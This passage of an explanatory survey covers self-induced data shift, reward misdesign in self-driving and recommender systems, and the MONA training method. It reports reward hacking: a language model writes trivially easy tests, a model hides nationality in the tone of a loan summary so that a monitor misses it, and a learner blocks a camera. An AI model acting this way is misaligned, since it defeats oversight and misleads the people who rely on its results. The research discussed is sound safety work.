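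The program then rebuilds the scene in a simulator. In some training episodes, the other road user repeats the unusual behaviour. In others, it reacts to the car according to a driving model, so that the policy doesn't learn to brake for everyone.

The researchers studied 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Chinese cities. They reconstructed 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle suddenly cuts in. They trained on at most 5% of the cases of each type and tested on all the cases. A car passes if it neither collides nor gets stuck.

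| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Starting the problem at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Starting at the first unusual behaviour | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The starting moment matters, since training brought almost no improvement when the researchers used the moment of the takeover itself. Even the best policy got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-in cases, so it avoided some collisions by failing to make progress.

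The method also correctly discarded 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving that stood in for needless takeovers. But if the policy makes a mistake while everyone else behaves normally, the method detects nothing unusual and discards a takeover that the policy should have learned from.

### Correcting the human correction

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used far more takeovers and kept the human response in the training data. Their data came from human-supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Filtering left 11,162 recordings, each covering 30 seconds before and after a takeover.

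A network can imitate these recordings, but if the human brakes too late, the network learns to brake late. Ren and colleagues instead create versions of the human manoeuvre that begin 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also add the driving network's own 32 planned paths and three random variations of each, in case the original plan was reasonable or the earlier manoeuvre would leave the road.

A second network scores all these paths. It learns to give higher scores to paths close to good human driving and lower scores to what the car did just before a takeover. The program replaces the recorded path only in the last six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores clearly higher. This changed 34% of the training targets in that period. The driving network then learns from the revised targets.

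The researchers tested the networks on 587 scenes they reconstructed from other takeovers. The table shows the share of scenes each network passed.

| Type of scene | Original network | Imitating the recordings | Learning from revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
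| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Direct imitation helped overall but slightly lowered the pass rate for cut-ins and obstacles. Replacing the recorded path whenever any other path scored higher changed 78% of the targets, and the overall pass rate was about two percentage points lower than with more selective replacement.

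Ren and colleagues also trained the driving network directly to maximise the score, but this raised the pass rate to only 77.3%. They suggest that as the driving network changed, it produced paths unlike those the scoring network had learned to judge. The Blocker in Road Runner failed for a similar reason.

The original network passed 71% of scenes in which a human had taken over. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary, but the automatic checks may also have missed faults, since they looked mainly for collisions and invalid plans. The surrounding traffic followed its recorded movements and could not react to the car's new behaviour. Ren and colleagues measured the improvement in reconstructed scenes and did not measure how often humans took over from the updated network on the road.

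## Telling wanted from unwanted self-caused change

A self-driving car's data can become calmer because the car has learned to drive well, or because it has found an easier way to collect reward. For Krueger and colleagues, a self-caused change is wanted if it serves the designers' goal and unwanted if it works against it.

### When the score points the wrong way

Their example of a wanted change is the collision alarm. Suppose it gives 100 warnings, and 90 of them would have been followed by a crash if nobody had reacted. If drivers brake in time in 85 of those cases, only 5 crashes follow, and an accuracy test counts the other 95 warnings as false. But 85 of those 95 are false only because drivers responded to the alarm, as its designers hoped.

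Krueger and colleagues use the news recommender as an example of an unwanted change. Suppose it predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for half of its readers and 50% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If its choice of articles drives the second half away, accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender doesn't predict anybody's clicks any better. They call this a form of cheating, because the designers wanted better predictions for the readers they already had.

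The useful change lowered the accuracy score and the harmful one raised it, so someone has to judge a change against the goal that the score was meant to measure.

### When a learner can gain by changing its data

Krueger and colleagues compare four settings:

| Setting | Can the learner gain by changing its later data? | Do the designers want it to? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
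| Myopic reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Supervised learning on i.i.d. data | No | Does not arise |
| Supervised learning whose predictions affect later data | Yes | No |

The first row holds only if the reward matches the goal. Krueger and colleagues point out that designers of real systems ultimately want intended behaviour, not high reward, so even ordinary reinforcement learning can produce unwanted changes.

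They also call an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. A training method *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than by chance; otherwise, the method *hides* it. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

The recommender has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. Training can hide this incentive by counting only the current click. Counting later clicks as well can reveal it, but the recommender may still not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles make people leave.

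Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour it would encourage. A recommender with a hidden incentive may still drive readers away by accident, but training doesn't favour doing so for the later benefits.

### A test that a myopic learner should pass

In a complicated system, it is hard to tell whether an incentive is hidden or the learner just failed to act on it, so Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests. In one, based on the prisoner's dilemma, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one, but it can't see the previous one.

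| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Steady cooperation earns 0 per round, so steady defection earns −1/2. Cooperating gives up 1/2 now to gain 1 in the next round, which is worth γ now if γ is the discount factor. Cooperating therefore yields a higher discounted return only if γ is above 1/2.

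The learners in the test had γ set to 0, so they should have defected. A learner that cooperates fails the test because it gives up immediate reward for a better situation later, which myopic training was supposed to prevent.

Learners trained with an ordinary policy gradient method almost always passed. Many failed when the researchers added *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, PBT replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Failures became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

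PBT can favour cooperation even if it compares only the latest rewards. If one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over another learner. Two rounds later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators still earn 0, so PBT begins to replace the defectors. This happens because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, and its latest reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

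A second mechanism is selection over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient method that summed the rewards in each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

Q-learning, the family of methods the Atari learners used, can fail even without an outer method. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous choice, its estimates would average 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0.

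In three of the five Q-learning runs that the main paper shows, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 learners mostly cooperated. These failures came from runs that started with an artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and a previous choice set to "cooperate". Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The results show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they are weaker evidence of how often this fails in practice. Krueger and colleagues tried only a few interval lengths, and their curves for PBT show average cooperation, which could come from a few learners that always cooperate or from many that sometimes do. Anyone who relies on myopia for safety still has to check the whole training procedure, including any automatic tuning.

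### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners rotate through copies of the same environment, making one choice in each before moving on. A learner that cooperates therefore improves the next round for the learner that follows it. Under population-based training (PBT), this makes the cooperator look worse than its successor, so cooperation no longer spreads.

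Swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary myopic learners in most versions of the test, but cooperation still reached 20% at times in PBT with ten learners and selection after every round. With swapping, no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. Swapping also worked in a supervised test where a learner could make a later target easier to predict by deliberately making a bad prediction.

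The researchers then tried it on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each round, a reader visits, the recommender picks the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Readers become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Seeing an article also increases their interest in its topic. The recommender can therefore cause both covariate shift and concept shift.

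Over 20 trials, PBT made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and interests changed more in total. Typically, only one type of reader was left after a few hundred rounds. PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training at accuracies below 60% and more change above 60%, so only fairly good recommenders seemed to exploit the shift.

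Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommender would change its readers, and they call it extremely crude. The simulation is evidence that a training method can speed up such a change, but not that real news sites behave this way.

Swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes under PBT here, and it made learning worse without PBT. The copies of the site started with the same readers but became different over time, so a recommender that had adapted to one copy was poorly suited to the next.

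Even where it works, swapping needs copies of the environment that do not influence each other. An engineer can copy a simulator, but not a real news site's audience or a city's drivers.

### Open roads for the wrong reason

In driving, the wanted change is more open road and larger gaps as a result of good driving, but bad driving can produce the same data. A car that crawls at 10 kilometres per hour behind a van doing 50 gains about 670 metres of open road in one minute. A car that frightens other drivers into keeping their distance also records large gaps.

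A car can also avoid difficult places. The Twizy earned reward for the distance it drove before the safety driver took over. Kendall and colleagues noted that a car rewarded this way might learn to avoid hard manoeuvres, such as right turns in the United Kingdom, which cross oncoming traffic. The car had no such choice on their test road. They suggested that later work make the reward depend on the route the car is told to take.

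Engineers therefore can't judge the change from the camera images alone. They also need to know whether the car arrived, how long it took, whether it followed the assigned route, and how often other drivers had to brake for it. The last is easy to miss. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that studies seldom examine how reward design affects overall traffic flow.

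Designers of self-driving cars often add *shaping rewards*, which give credit for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that combining these with safety rewards can leave a car permanently following others at low speed.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger case from cars trained in the CARLA simulator with the reward from Roach, an earlier driving program. Part of this reward depends on how close the car's speed is to a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car standing at a red light keeps collecting reward. Because CARLA's lights stay red for long periods and green for short ones, some cars learned to stay put on green and wait for the next red.

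In many training runs, the cars eventually learned to start moving, but they still slowed down near green lights, presumably to catch the next red light. A car that waits at a green light may record calm traffic and no collisions, so its data could look like a careful driver's.

### Rewards that favour a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 included shaping rewards. One shaping reward gave credit for larger distances from other vehicles, which a car could achieve by driving very slowly or by intimidating other drivers.

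For nine of the rewards, the researchers could calculate the total for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Under seven of them, the crashing car got the higher total.

The reward at the start of this subject has the same fault. It gives one point per metre and minus 100 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5,000 − 100 = 4,900 points, while a parked car scores none. Driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 100 metres between crashes. At the human rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 829 million points for driving and parking to score the same.

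Knox and colleagues similarly calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally under each of the nine rewards. Even under the strictest, driving scored better than parking until crashes per kilometre reached about 2,000 times the team's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was meant for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

These calculations concern the rewards, not how often the trained cars crashed. Small penalties also have a practical use, because a realistic crash penalty may teach a car that has just started learning to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

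### Fixing the reward

Researchers disagree about whether to improve the reward, hide the incentive by shortening the horizon, or limit the means the learner may use when it can gain from an unwanted change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends revising the reward when the reward is wrong, and fixing bugs or enforcing limits when the environment lets the learner bypass the task. It adds that the boundary between the two cases is fuzzy.

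Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward so that their car earns it only for the share of the route it completes. Waiting at a light therefore earns nothing. Minor violations, such as speeding, reduce the reward, and major ones, such as collisions, end the episode. Because the car can complete at most 100% of a route, it can't keep collecting reward by repeating some behaviour.

The table compares driving scores in CARLA, averaged over five training runs. Batch size is the number of examples per training update.

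| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The simpler reward did worse with small batches because it gives the policy less guidance early in training. With large batches, cars trained on Roach's reward failed to drive at all on many routes, since a stationary car could still earn credit for its position and direction. Large batches let Jaeger and colleagues train on 300 million examples in a week on eight graphics processors. The resulting policy scored 64 points, 42 more than Roach.

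A better reward can thus remove a bad shortcut and improve driving, though this takes more data and computing. This is strong evidence that changing the reward can fix faults designers have noticed, but it doesn't help with faults they have missed. The test also measured only the car's own progress and violations, not whether other drivers had to make way for it.

Scoring rules that work well for tests can also have loopholes in training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that compares a planned path with paths that human raters scored, but checks the car's position only at three and five seconds. A policy trained on this score could plan an implausible path between those times. The researchers kept the official score for testing, but in training they checked the position at every second from one to five.

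New reward terms can cause problems of their own. A recommender's designers might add a bonus for each reader who stays. If the bonus is too small, the recommender will still get more reward by driving away unpredictable readers, and if it is too large, the recommender may keep readers with poor but addictive articles.

### Hiding the incentive with a short horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that fixing rewards after the fact works only if somebody can detect the bad behaviour. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an *approval* score. This score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. They prove that this method removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, although an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement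 remains.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks where a learner could gain by setting up a later trick:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests.
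- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the new text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always indicated the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed it. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality.
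- **Moving boxes.** In a small grid world, a learner should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. With a long horizon, the learner blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

The camera task is the most direct example of a learner changing its situation for the wrong reason. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the published data that, in a version trained with PPO, ordinary training produced the trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

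Those results used approval computed from a policy known to behave well. Heath also tested approval computed as the difference between two trained models' predictions, one for the probability of the intended behaviour and one for the probability of the trick. In the best run, the trick never appeared, but the learner did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the learner probably didn't have time to learn the task. The results do not show that learned approval can be both safe and useful.

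The source of the approval also matters, because approval that depends on actual outcomes can bring back the incentive that the short horizon had removed. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The trained model again hid the nationality in its tone, because this helped the frozen model decide.

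MONA also doesn't stop tricks that take a single step. In the coding task, a model could still write a program that simply returns the expected answers to its tests.

A short horizon also removes the learner's own reason to seek better situations, including the ones its designers want. A car trained this way would brake before a bend only if the overseer gave it credit for braking. It would also miss good strategies that no overseer understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and they don't recommend it for today's systems, because people can still usually detect and fix those systems' faults.

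### Limiting the means

A short horizon can also leave out the harm a change does later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a recommender more attention now but makes readers trust the site less later. A recommender with a short horizon would therefore always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would avoid it. The paper notes that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

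In another of their examples, a longer horizon makes things worse. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe them. The first recommendation of one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. Over three rounds the total is +100, so a system that maximizes this total will turn him into a believer. Changing the horizon can therefore remove one kind of unwanted influence and create another.

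Bob's case also raises a problem for the criterion itself. A collision alarm doesn't change its designers' wish for fewer crashes, but a recommender can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Bob would call the change unwanted before his preferences changed, but approve of it afterwards.

One response is to control the changes directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose predicting, before a recommender is released, how it will change its users' preferences, then flagging unwanted changes and penalising them in training. This method still requires someone to decide which changes are unwanted.

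Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of making that decision, including using the person's preferences at the start, at the end or at each moment. All eight either allowed harmful influence in some cases or were too cautious. One of the strictest allows only actions that leave people's preferences developing as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule was to do nothing. The rule also excludes good influence, such as a tutor getting a student interested in mathematics.

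Another rule permits influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does.

Limits are easier to set in driving, because a collision is a failure whatever the car has learned. Jaeger and colleagues set such a limit by ending the episode after a collision, and the car could still learn to drive. A limit on every effect on other people would be far more restrictive. If the car could never make any road user worse off than if it had stayed parked, it could hardly ever drive, because almost every trip delays somebody.
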